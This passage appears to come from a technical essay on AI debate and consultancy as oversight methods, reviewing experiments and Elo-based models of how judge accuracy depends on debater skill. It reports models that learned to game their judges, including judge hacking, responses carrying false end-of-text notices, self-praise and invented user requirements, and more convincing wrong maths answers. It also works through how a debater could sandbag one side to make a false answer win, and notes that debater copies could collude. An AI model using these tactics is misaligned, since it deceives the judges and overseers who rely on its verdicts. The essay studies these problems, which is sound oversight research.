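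Another experiment from 2024 used 100 grade-school maths problems, each with an invented wrong solution. Seven models debated in a single round before four judges, and more persuasive debaters did not lead to more accurate verdicts. Strangely, two of the four judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven, and even GPT-4o as a judge ranked it only fifth. One possible reason is that an overall rating averages a debater's performance on both sides. A model that argues well for correct solutions but weakly for wrong ones gets a mediocre rating, even though judges are very accurate when it debates itself. With enough models like that, persuasiveness and accuracy would look unrelated, whatever effect skill has on accuracy.

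A follow-up from the same project reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is a poor way to compare protocols. If a judge simply believed whatever answer an AI chose to defend, its accuracy would be excellent, because current models mostly choose the correct answer. But the AI would have no incentive to keep doing so. They propose measuring the incentive directly, with what they call the agent score difference:

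ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the agent argues for that one. If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

The two probabilities usually come from separate conversations and don't have to add up to 1. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, p(false) is 1 − p(true), because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we call "the agent". The ASD is then the log-odds of the true answer. For matched debaters it therefore measures the same thing as the gap between the two Elo ratings, but in different units and based on the judge's stated confidence instead of wins.

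Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some debaters a calculator, which the judge (GPT-4o mini) did not have, and ran tests on 100 maths problems from the same dataset. They reported their results as squared errors instead of logarithms. Converted to probabilities, these results mean the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% without help and about 85% after a simultaneous debate. In consultancy, the judge believed a truthful consultant only 14 to 18 percentage points more than a lying one.

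Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report that the incentive to be truthful grew with the debaters' capability. They measure capability as the score an agent can expect, averaged over the two answers, with more weight on the answer that scores higher. If each model faces its own copy, both this expected score and the ASD depend on the same number, the judge's probability for the truth. When the judge favours the truth, both rise as the judge becomes more confident in it. The positive relationship is therefore built into the measures and is not good evidence that skill helps the truth. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating debaters against other debaters and measuring accuracy separately.

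### Search programs with adjustable strength

Language models differ in many ways at once, so a 2026 experiment used search programs as debaters instead, in a more elaborate version of the 2018 digit game. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only four of a picture's 36 squares. In consultancy, one program names what the picture shows and chooses all four squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four to make the judge doubt the first program's answer.

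The experimenters could set each debating program's strength. The program ranks its possible moves by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top few. At the weakest setting it picks from all the moves, and at the strongest it always picks the best one. Two debaters with the same setting are matched by design.

As the programs grew stronger, consultancy got worse on all six sets of images. The consultant named the right class less often, with drops ranging from 3.1 percentage points on ordinary handwritten digits to 22.8 points on a version of the digits without the simplest statistical differences between classes. Debate held roughly steady, and at full strength it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it had started.

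This looks like cancellation, with two qualifications. The first program chooses its own answer in this game, so the result doesn't directly measure the truth advantage. The weakest setting is also already a strong baseline. If a program treats the squares as random, its best answer is the class the judge would favour on average across the thousands of possible choices of four squares. That answer was right 93.5% of the time on ordinary digits, and debate between equally strong debaters never beat it by more than 2.9 points.

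The judge in these tests was trained only on randomly chosen squares, so a strong consultant could search for the rare squares that led it to the wrong answer. Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. It is much harder when an opponent chooses half the squares. When the experimenters instead trained the judges on squares that the programs had chosen, debate no longer did better than consultancy. On ordinary digits, with judges that were also given the program's answer, the best version of debate reached 94.1%, against 94.4% for consultancy. Debate's earlier lead had come mostly from the opponent protecting a judge that wasn't trained on squares chosen by the programs.

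### What may decide between rising and flat

A judge who cannot see the story depends on the debaters for nearly everything. In Khan's experiment, the model judge was at chance without them, so better debaters could raise its accuracy a lot. On a closed task, the judge can form its own view and largely ignore the debate. In the difference model, much of the score then comes from the judge's own opinion, and the debaters' skill changes few verdicts. That would explain why both the ratings and the accuracies differed so little on these tasks.

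Judges need a way to check hidden evidence. Khan and colleagues compared debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate when free argument was added, and least accurate with arguments alone. Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer can make up a version of the story in which it is right. The part of a debate that depends most on rhetoric therefore helped the false side.

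The image game had hidden evidence too, and the judge could trust every square it saw, yet accuracy stayed flat. The difference may be in how much skill it takes to find useful evidence. A few random squares from a picture often show roughly what it is, but a few random sentences from a story almost never answer a question about the plot, so skill at finding the right ones matters much more.

The debaters also have to know something the judge doesn't. Khan and colleagues tried debates in which GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, with no hidden text. On nine of ten standard tests, debate did worse than asking a model for the answer. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help Claude 2, a weaker judge. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters didn't seem to know enough to make a convincing case for anything. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern on the closed tasks in 2024. Debate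 gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone but made Gemini Pro 1.5 worse when it judged copies of itself.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. None of those debaters had much practice at debating, and the judges may have had even less at judging. Experiments that train models for debate, such as those in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, are closer to how debate is meant to be used.

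### Critics and weaker judges in 2026

Newer models allow a harder test, in which the judge sees the whole problem but is less able to solve it than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, labels the solution right or wrong and explains why. After two rounds of discussion, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct.

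The critic can agree with the proposer, and both can win or lose together. So this is not a contest between matched opponents, and often there is no opposing persuasion to cancel. The experiment tests whether a weak judge can use a stronger model's criticism. It compares this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution and nobody criticises it.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict when it should have. A judge who approves everything scores badly on this measure, even if most solutions are correct.

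| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | p-value | How often the judge checked claims: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | below 0.001 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | below 0.01 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | below 0.01 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 0.23 | 82% → 31% |
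| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 0.93 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped on three of the five pairings, mostly because the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. They rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The size of the gain depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points, still well beyond chance. Extra computing doesn't seem to explain the gain, since adding a second consultant did not close the gap on that pairing.

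Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them wasn't enough, since this was true of every model they tested.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves, but in the other two they did so much less after a critic had spoken, and often just summarised the criticism. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis.

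The successful judges may not have done much checking. The figures in the table cover only cases in which the judge reached the right verdict. On the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, as they would have if they had copied it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is to be expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. This is fairly harmless when the critic has no reason to mislead, but a critic arguing for a wrong verdict could exploit it.

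The same work adds three sets of difficult maths problems, and debate then helped on five of eight combinations of task and models. In one of the new successes, on maths, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after a debate. The proposer's one-sided defence made the judge worse, and debate only avoided that loss. On code and logic, however, the successful pairings beat a judge who saw only the solution by 15 to 19 points.

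A commenter objected that macro-F1 might automatically favour debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly and consultancy makes judges approve too many solutions. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, however often the guesser approves. Debate still led by 13 to 14 points on the three original successes and by about 6 points on the two in maths.

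Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds on the three original successes, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and its scores did not measurably change.

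## Judging two sides together without rebuttal

The cancellation argument requires two matched cases but no rebuttal. In the difference model, equal skill cancels out even if neither debater has read the other's argument. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in which later rounds changed almost no verdicts, also suggest that having a second case may matter more than rebuttal. To measure the effect of comparison alone, researchers can give the judge two opposing cases without rebuttals.

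### Double consultancy

Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran this comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Like Khan and colleagues, they used questions about short stories that the judge could not read. They trained a small Llama 3 model as the consultant, to persuade a judge that read only its side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the answers assigned to the consultant were correct.

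They then collected verdicts on the same consultant's arguments in three ways. Single consultancy is the usual one-sided format. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer in two separate sittings, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases in one transcript, but each case was written without seeing the other. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to debate, giving each side a second speech in which it could respond to the first round.

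| Format | Judge accuracy, all questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. It closed nearly all of the gap on the easier questions and about 60% of it on the harder ones. The easier questions are the 66% on which the debating model, early in training, picked the correct answer when it could choose which one to defend.

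Averaging the two verdicts helps because it cancels the judge's gullibility. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after reading a case for A, and gives answer B a 70% chance after reading a case for B. Judged separately, both cases succeed, so one verdict must be wrong. But the second verdict leaves A with a 30% chance, so A averages 55% and wins. A judge who is too trusting by the same amount in both sittings still ranks the answers correctly. With a single consultant, the judge has to guess how convincing a case must be before accepting it, but with two cases the judge can compare them.

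The difference model also roughly predicts the size of the gain. With Gaussian noise and the best possible threshold, a judge who is right 68% of the time about single cases should be right about 75% of the time when comparing two. Double consultancy reached 75%. The close match is partly luck, because the same calculation predicts 75% for ensembled consultancy, which reached only 72%. That shortfall may arise because a judge applies a slightly different standard in each sitting, which adds noise that reading both cases together would cancel.

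Persuasive skill can cancel out only if the second case opposes the first. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, but this did not close the gap to debate. The second consultant wrote and defended its own solution, so both consultants could easily be defending the same answer, which would give the judge more advocacy but no opposing score to subtract.

### Better consultants, same accuracy

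Training made the consultants more persuasive, and the judge went from siding with them 36% of the time to about half the time. But consultant training didn't make judges more accurate in any of the three formats, whereas debate training raised accuracy by four points.

The cancellation argument predicts flat accuracy for double consultancy, and the consultants' behaviour suggests why the prediction held here. Over the course of training, they quoted the story about 70% less, though this estimate is very noisy. In the final version, 98% of the quoted material in the second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues reason that if a simple strategy such as repetition persuades equally well whether the claim is true or false, then learning it can't make the judge more accurate. By the same reasoning, it can't make the judge less accurate when both sides use it, so what the consultants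 had learned, which was persuasion in the narrow sense, cancelled out.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the measured trend was too noisy to rule out a small rise or fall. Accuracy was also flat in single consultancy, where nothing cancels and a lone consultant should eventually mislead the judge as its skill grows. These consultants had not become persuasive enough to do so. In the difference model, raising acceptance from 36% to 50% brings the consultant's skill up to the judge's bar and changes accuracy only from about 66% to 68%. Accuracy starts to fall once skill passes the bar. In the earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, where accuracy did fall in consultancy, the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. More training could have brought the later experiment's consultants to the same rate, and only then would accuracy in single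 and double consultancy have clearly diverged.

### The last two points

Debate still leads double consultancy by two points. Rebuttal, which debate adds to the transcript, may explain this lead, but so may training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not.

To separate the two explanations, Arnesen and colleagues trained additional debaters and consultants to give only one speech each. The speeches are simultaneous, so neither side can rebut the other. Debate and double consultancy therefore become the same format, and the models differ only in their training. Judges were as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech debates. At the start of training, they were also equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From halfway through, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although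 the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant.

Most or all of the last two points therefore seem to come from what the debaters learned by facing an opponent in training. Rebuttal contributed little, either because the models were bad at it or because the judge ignored it. One published transcript suggests that the models were bad at it. Both debaters open their second speeches by saying that the other's argument rests on a misinterpretation of a character's words. Either side can use this stock reply, so its effect cancels out. The rest of each speech mostly restates the debater's own case.

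Rebuttal might be more useful to better debaters and to judges who need more help. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal round did help once they deliberately weakened the judge.

### Persuasion still pays

Developers also want to use the judge's verdicts as training rewards. Even if equal persuasive skill has no effect on the verdict, each debater earns more reward by becoming slightly more persuasive than the other.

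The slope of the Elo curve gives the size of this gain. If P is the probability that the truthful side wins, then for a small increase in its skill lead g:

dP/dg = (ln 10 / 400) × P(1 − P) ≈ 0.0058 × P(1 − P)

If the truth advantage is 200 points and the debaters are equally skilled, P is 0.76 and P(1 − P) is about 0.18. Ten extra Elo points of skill then raise the truthful side's win rate from 76% to about 77%. If the debater defending the false answer gains the ten points instead, its win rate rises by the same amount, from 24% to about 25%.

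The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. In an even contest, ten extra points of skill raise a debater's chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 when the truth advantage is 400 points. Other bell-shaped noise distributions give a different formula but the same pattern. Extra persuasive skill therefore matters most when the debaters are matched and the question is hard enough that the truth gives little advantage, and these are the conditions in which developers would most like to use debate.

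If both debaters gain ten points, their gains cancel and the judge is again right 76% of the time. Neither debater wins more often than before, but either would have won less often if only the other had improved. The contest is as close as before, so another ten points would help either debater as much as the last ten did, and the incentive to become more persuasive remains. A lone consultant's incentive shrinks as the acceptance rate rises. In the earlier example of a consultant facing a fixed bar, ten extra points raise the acceptance rate by 1.3 percentage points when the consultant's skill equals the bar, by 0.5 when it is 400 points above the bar, and by less than 0.1 when it is 800 points above.

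This isn't necessarily bad. A debater gets the same reward for gaining ten points with a decisive quotation as with a confident tone, so what the debaters learn depends on which is easier to find.

### Two samples from one model

In many training methods, a model produces several responses, or samples, to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two samples are equally persuasive on average because they come from the same weights and instructions, but in any given pair, one may happen to sound more certain or to skip the step that a reader would question.

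Suppose that the samples' persuasive skill has a standard deviation of 50 Elo points, and that they are otherwise equally good. Each has a 50% chance of winning before anyone reads them, but the winners are on average about 14 points more persuasive than the losers. Training moves the model towards the winners, so the next pair is slightly more persuasive on average, and the same selection happens again.

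Two samples may also give the same answer, unlike debaters who have to defend opposite ones. If two in three of a model's solutions are correct and the samples are independent, both are right in 44% of pairs, both are wrong in 11%, and one of each appears in 44%. The real share of mixed pairs is probably lower, since both attempts tend to fail on a hard question. When both samples are right or both are wrong, the truth advantage is zero and the winner is whichever one the judge likes better. If both are wrong, a judge who has to choose between them always rewards a wrong solution, while a judge who reads solutions one at a time can reject both.

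### Pairwise judging as a training reward

Kenton and colleagues tried pairwise judging as an alternative to debate. The judge read two solutions that the model in training had written in separate attempts at the same maths problem. The solution the judge preferred earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one would stop the judge from falling for the wrong one.

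Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did when the judge approved or rejected one solution at a time. Kenton and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison trained the model more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but that these preferences depended on more than correctness. This fits the derivation above, since a comparison picks up small differences in persuasiveness that would be missed if the judge marked each solution "correct" separately.

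The experiment was preliminary. It used the whole dataset, with no separate validation set, as did the single-solution run it was compared with. The researchers collected seven votes instead of the usual eight to match the total number of judgments, so the amount of judging doesn't explain the result. They did not study the solutions in detail, so it is unclear which tricks the model learned or whether the judge was more often wrong about mixed pairs.

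A similar problem appeared in a second experiment, on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded each response with the share of the model's other responses to the same prompt that it beat. Because every comparison has one winner and one loser, the average reward stays at one half however persuasive the responses become. An individual response could still get a higher reward by beating more of the others, and that was enough to change the model drastically.

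The outcome depended on the judge. Liu and colleagues trained two small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. The judge that gave its verdict immediately agreed with the larger model on 90% of comparisons, and the one that reasoned first agreed on 95%. When the first judge was used for training, the trained model's responses scored well with that judge but not with the larger one. Training with the second judge produced responses that scored well with both, but through deception. These responses contained false notices that the text had ended, repeated praise of their own quality, and invented user requirements that the response met.

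The invented requirements can also make the judge mark down the other response, which is possible only in a comparison. This model scored 86.2% on the difficult prompts of a public benchmark, about level with OpenAI's much larger o3. The benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare each response with a fixed rival's. An otherwise similar model trained on single-response scores reached 39.1%, but the two runs used judges of different sizes, so the pairwise reward may not explain the whole difference.

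Pairwise judging can still be the better choice when the judge is weak. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) compares correct chains of reasoning with versions produced using a hint, with a stronger model's quality judgments as the standard. Small judges did little better than guessing when they scored one chain at a time, but their pairwise choices were much more stable. The paper also attributes the poor results of training on single scores to these near-random judgments. So pairwise judging can be more accurate on a given pair and still reward persuasion more efficiently once a model trains against it. Which effect matters more depends on how unreliable the single scores are and how long the training lasts.

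### More convincing wrong answers

The most detailed study of how selecting among a model's own answers affects their accuracy had a judge assess each answer separately. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each grade-school maths question, then judged each one without seeing the correct answer. Training paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and made the accepted one more likely.

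After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In five-round runs, approval held near 90% and accuracy was still flat. When Zhou changed only the reward, giving it for correct answers instead of approved ones, approval did not rise and accuracy improved by three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

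The wrong answers that won were shorter than before and neatly laid out, without decoration, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic. They also fooled judges not used in the training. Zhou showed the wrong answers to models from three families, and 55% of them won approval from all three.

The judge saw one answer at a time, so the study doesn't test whether persuasive skill cancels out between opponents. Zhou describes the setting as close to consultancy and treats debate as a separate mechanism. The study does show that training can make a model's mistakes more convincing even when the answers being compared come from sources of equal average skill. Every accepted answer and its rejected partner came from the same model, and preferring one to the other was enough to produce this effect.

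The low accuracy also matters, because the gap between approval and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou had deliberately kept the model from reasoning at length, which held it at 20% correct and allowed a gap of up to 80 points. The gap was already about 51 points before training, and training widened it to 74. When the model could reason normally and got most questions right, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. When the experiment was repeated with a different model, Gemma 3, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

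Pairwise judging would probably not have helped when only 20% of the sampled answers were correct. If the samples are independent, both answers are wrong in 64% of pairs, and the judge would be picking the more convincing of two wrong answers. A debate in which one side always defends the correct answer avoids this, but whoever sets it up has to make sure that one of the two answers is correct.

Zhou found a different remedy, making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the other answer still in view. It could solve 93% of these problems unaided, so it had already been able to catch the mistakes. The judge's own answer served as the second case, and the model in training had no influence over it.

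Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did worse when it committed first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, so an opponent has to supply the second case.

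## When one debater is more capable

A developer who doesn't trust a powerful model may not want a second copy of it as the opponent, because two copies could cooperate to mislead the judge. A smaller model or a person may be easier to trust but will probably be the weaker debater. The skill gap is then no longer zero, and the difference model gives an estimate of the resulting harm.

### The price of a skill gap

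Suppose that the truth is worth 200 Elo points, that there is no side bias, and that one debater is G points more skilled than the other. If the stronger debater always argues for the false answer, the truthful side wins with probability F(200 − G). That is 50% when the gap equals the truth advantage, and lower for any larger gap. If a coin toss decides who defends which answer, the judge's average accuracy for a truth advantage d is:

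accuracy = ½ F(d + G) + ½ F(d − G)

| Skill gap | Accuracy if the stronger debater defends the truth | Accuracy if it defends the false answer | Average with random sides | How often the stronger debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 50% |
| 100 | 85% | 64% | 74% | 60% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 400 | 97% | 24% | 60% | 86% |
| 600 | 99% | 9% | 54% | 95% |

The judge's average accuracy falls steadily towards 50% as the skill gap widens. A wider gap helps the truthful debater in the half of debates where that debater is stronger, and hurts them in the other half. The help changes fewer verdicts because the truthful debater was already likely to win those debates. At a gap of 200 points, the judge sides with the stronger debater exactly as often as with the truthful one, and at wider gaps the judge sides with the stronger debater more often.

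If sides are assigned at random, a skill gap of 50 points lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so the debaters don't have to be perfectly matched. But the same gap lowers accuracy by 5.6 percentage points if the stronger debater always argues for the false answer.

Skill gaps between ordinary models can be large. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60 when each chose among 16 arguments. Overall ratings understate skill gaps, as the earlier calculation showed. With a truth advantage of 200 points, this difference in ratings corresponds to a skill gap of about 260 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo would then win only about 41% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo when defending the truth. This estimate is rough because the 200 points come from debates between two copies of the stronger model.

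A skill gap also weakens the stronger debater's incentive to be honest when it can choose its own answer. Against an equal opponent, it wins 76% of the time with the true answer and 24% with the false one, so honesty raises its win rate by 52 percentage points. With a 400-point skill lead, it wins 97% of the time with the true answer and 76% with the false one, a difference of only 21 percentage points. With a 600-point lead, the difference falls to 8 percentage points.

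### When one side searches longer

Two copies of the same model are also unequal if one gets more attempts at finding a persuasive argument. In the earlier best-of-N example, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the truth advantage is 1. The best of 10 arguments is on average 1.54 units above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 units above. A liar who chooses from 100 arguments while the honest debater chooses from 10 therefore gains about 0.97 units, which nearly cancels the truth advantage. The honest debater then wins about 51% of the time, compared with 89% if both have 10 arguments and 95% if both have 100.

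With Gaussian noise, a tenfold advantage in attempts is worth less as both sides search more. A liar with 10,000 arguments against 1,000 gains only 0.61 units. With Gumbel noise of scale 1, the advantage never shrinks. If the honest side has n attempts and the liar has m, then:

odds that the truthful side wins = e^d × n/m

This is the litigation formula with attempts in place of effort. When d is 1 and the liar has ten times as many attempts, the truthful side wins 21% of the time, whether the two sides have 10 and 100 attempts or 1,000 and 10,000. With the power-law noise from the earlier table, the truthful side's chance of winning falls towards 9% as both numbers grow in the same ratio. Designers who match debaters by giving them the same weights therefore also need to give them equal computing budgets.

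### Swapping sides

Researchers already compare debaters by having them swap sides. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses this method, as do Khan and colleagues. Averaging a debater's win rates over both sides removes the difference between the answers. Researchers can also use the same pair of debates to remove the difference between the debaters and isolate the difference between the answers, as the following derivation shows.

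Suppose that the judge states a probability for answer A after each debate, and that its log-odds match the difference between the two scores. Let a be A's advantage over answer B, which is d if A is true and −d if A is false. The stronger debater leads by G points. Without side bias, the judge's log-odds for A, measured in Elo points, are:

stronger debater defends A: L₁ = a + G + noise

weaker debater defends A: L₂ = a − G + noise

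average: (L₁ + L₂)/2 = a + average noise

The skill gap cancels when the debaters swap sides and the two results are averaged in points, even though nobody has measured it. Suppose A is true, the truth advantage is 200 points and the skill gap is 400. Ignoring noise, the judge gives A a 97% chance (600 points) when the stronger debater defends it and a 24% chance (−200 points) when the weaker one does. The average is 200 points, or a 76% chance.

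Two debates also average out some of the noise. If the noise follows the Elo curve and is independent between the debates, the judge is right 83% of the time whatever the gap between the debaters, including when they are equal. A single debate with randomly assigned sides would give 60% accuracy at the gap considered here.

Half the difference between L₁ and L₂ is an estimate of the gap between the two debaters. A developer could average this estimate over many questions to measure how unequal the debaters are without knowing any of the correct answers.

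The agent score difference used by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also compares the same agent on both assignments. But it uses log-probabilities, which can't rise above zero, so a skill gap doesn't fully cancel. In the example, the stronger debater's score difference is 0.24, compared with 1.15 against an equal opponent. With log-odds, it would be the same in both cases. The lower number is still useful because it reflects how little a dominant debater gains from honesty.

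#### Verdicts without degrees

Swapping works less well if the judge only names a winner. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger debater wins both debates on about 74% of questions, so the verdicts contradict each other. Breaking these ties with a coin toss brings accuracy back to 60%.

The remaining verdicts are still useful. If the noise is independent and follows the Elo curve, an answer that wins both debates is true with odds of 10^(2d/400), where d is the truth advantage in Elo points. For an advantage of 200 points, the odds are 10 to 1, whatever the skill gap between the debaters. A larger gap does make such answers rarer. With the same 200-point advantage, one answer wins both debates on 63% of questions when the debaters are equal, 26% at a gap of 400 points and 10% at a gap of 600. A developer who can leave some questions undecided could use only answers that win both debates.

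#### Saturated judgments

Graded judgments can fail in a similar way if they reach the end of the scale. Khan's human judges gave confidences between 5% and 95%, which limits the log-odds to about 512 Elo points in either direction. In the example, the stronger debater's 600 points would count as 512, and the average would fall from 200 to 156. If the gap were more than 712 points, the judge would give 95% to whichever answer the stronger debater defended, and the average truth advantage would be zero.

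Model judges may report extreme confidence too readily. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in Khan's experiment, and in some cases it reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, with more than 98% confidence both times. Averaging two such judgments gives little information about which answer is better supported.

#### Additive skill and equal effort

The derivation assumes that each debater's skill adds the same amount to either answer. If it doesn't, the average of the two debates gives the mean of the two debaters' own truth advantages. A weak debater that misses the decisive evidence lowers this mean, and swapping can't make up for evidence that neither debater finds. A judge's bias towards one answer also remains after the swap, since it affects both debates in the same direction. A bias towards the last speaker cancels if the same debater speaks last both times.

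The debaters also have to try equally hard on both assignments. Suppose the stronger debater wants the judge to accept the false answer. When it has to defend the true one, it can hold back w points of its skill:

average lead of the truthful side = d − w/2

If the truth advantage is 200 points, a debater can make the false answer win on average by holding back more than 400 points. This threshold doesn't depend on the debater's lead over its opponent, so an equally matched debater could do the same. The judge would see a persuasive case for the false answer and a weak one for the truth, just as if the false answer had better support.

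Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier debate experiments, assumes that models can simulate honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well when instructed to. Even without hidden aims, effort or ability may differ between sides, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports.

### A gap between judge and debaters

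Some studies of "capability gaps" in debate compare the debaters with the judge rather than with each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, capability asymmetry means that the debaters are more capable than the judge. Both debaters are copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so there is no skill gap between them.

The same is true of the most quoted numerical estimate, from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and gives each model a separate Elo rating for each role. It compares these ratings with the models' general capability, measured by their Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. In the paper's debate game, one model was the judge and another played both debaters.

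On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' rating did not rise with capability. A judge was therefore wrong about as often with two strong debaters as with two weak ones, as cancellation predicts for matched debaters. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on QuALITY, the reading test on which Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. But they used only 20 questions from each dataset, so they could easily have missed a moderate rise in the debaters' rating.

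They then used the fitted ratings to study oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. At a gap of 400 points in general capability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, against 9.4% to 13.5% for their three other games. Elasky and colleagues correctly cite debate's rate as the highest of the four, but the comparison favors debate because a judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time in the debate game, while random players almost never win the others.

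The estimate also relies on extrapolation, because the models in the experiment spanned only 274 points. The weaker party is the judge, so the 51.7% figure does not measure how an honest debater fares against a stronger liar.

### A small critic against a large model

Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes ran a small direct test with unequal debaters, described in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Llama 3 405B defended its own code, some of it deliberately unsafe, against Llama 3 8B, and another copy of the 8B model judged. The judge caught 41.2% of the unsafe programs after a debate, while the 8B model caught 70.6% when it checked the code without one.

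The results look different when safe programs are included. Only 73 programs were usable, 34 of them unsafe.

| | Unsafe programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After debate | 14 of 34 | 14 of 39 | 53% |
| Without debate | 24 of 34 | 28 of 39 | 48% |

Without a debate, the small model flagged safe programs as often as unsafe ones, so it caught more unsafe programs only because it flagged more programs overall. Debate made the judge accept more programs of both kinds, so the large model's skill helped it both when it was right and when it was lying. The difference model predicts this when the stronger debater always argues that the code is safe, because the skill gap then acts like a side bias towards "safe".

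Kraak and colleagues did not test two large debaters against each other, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the skill gap from the effect of debate. The critic was the same model as the judge, so it probably lacked the advantage over the judge that debate seemed to need in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

Size is also an unreliable measure of persuasive skill. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) examines how much models change one another's answers. Larger models were more influential overall, but mostly because they influenced models of their own kind. When large and small models from the same family were mixed, the larger ones no longer had a systematic advantage. Small Gemma and Llama models had at least as much influence as large ones, though small Qwen models had little effect on large Qwen judges. Although these were not debates with opposing advocates,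 they show why developers should measure a skill gap instead of inferring it from parameter count.

### Human experts against AI advocates

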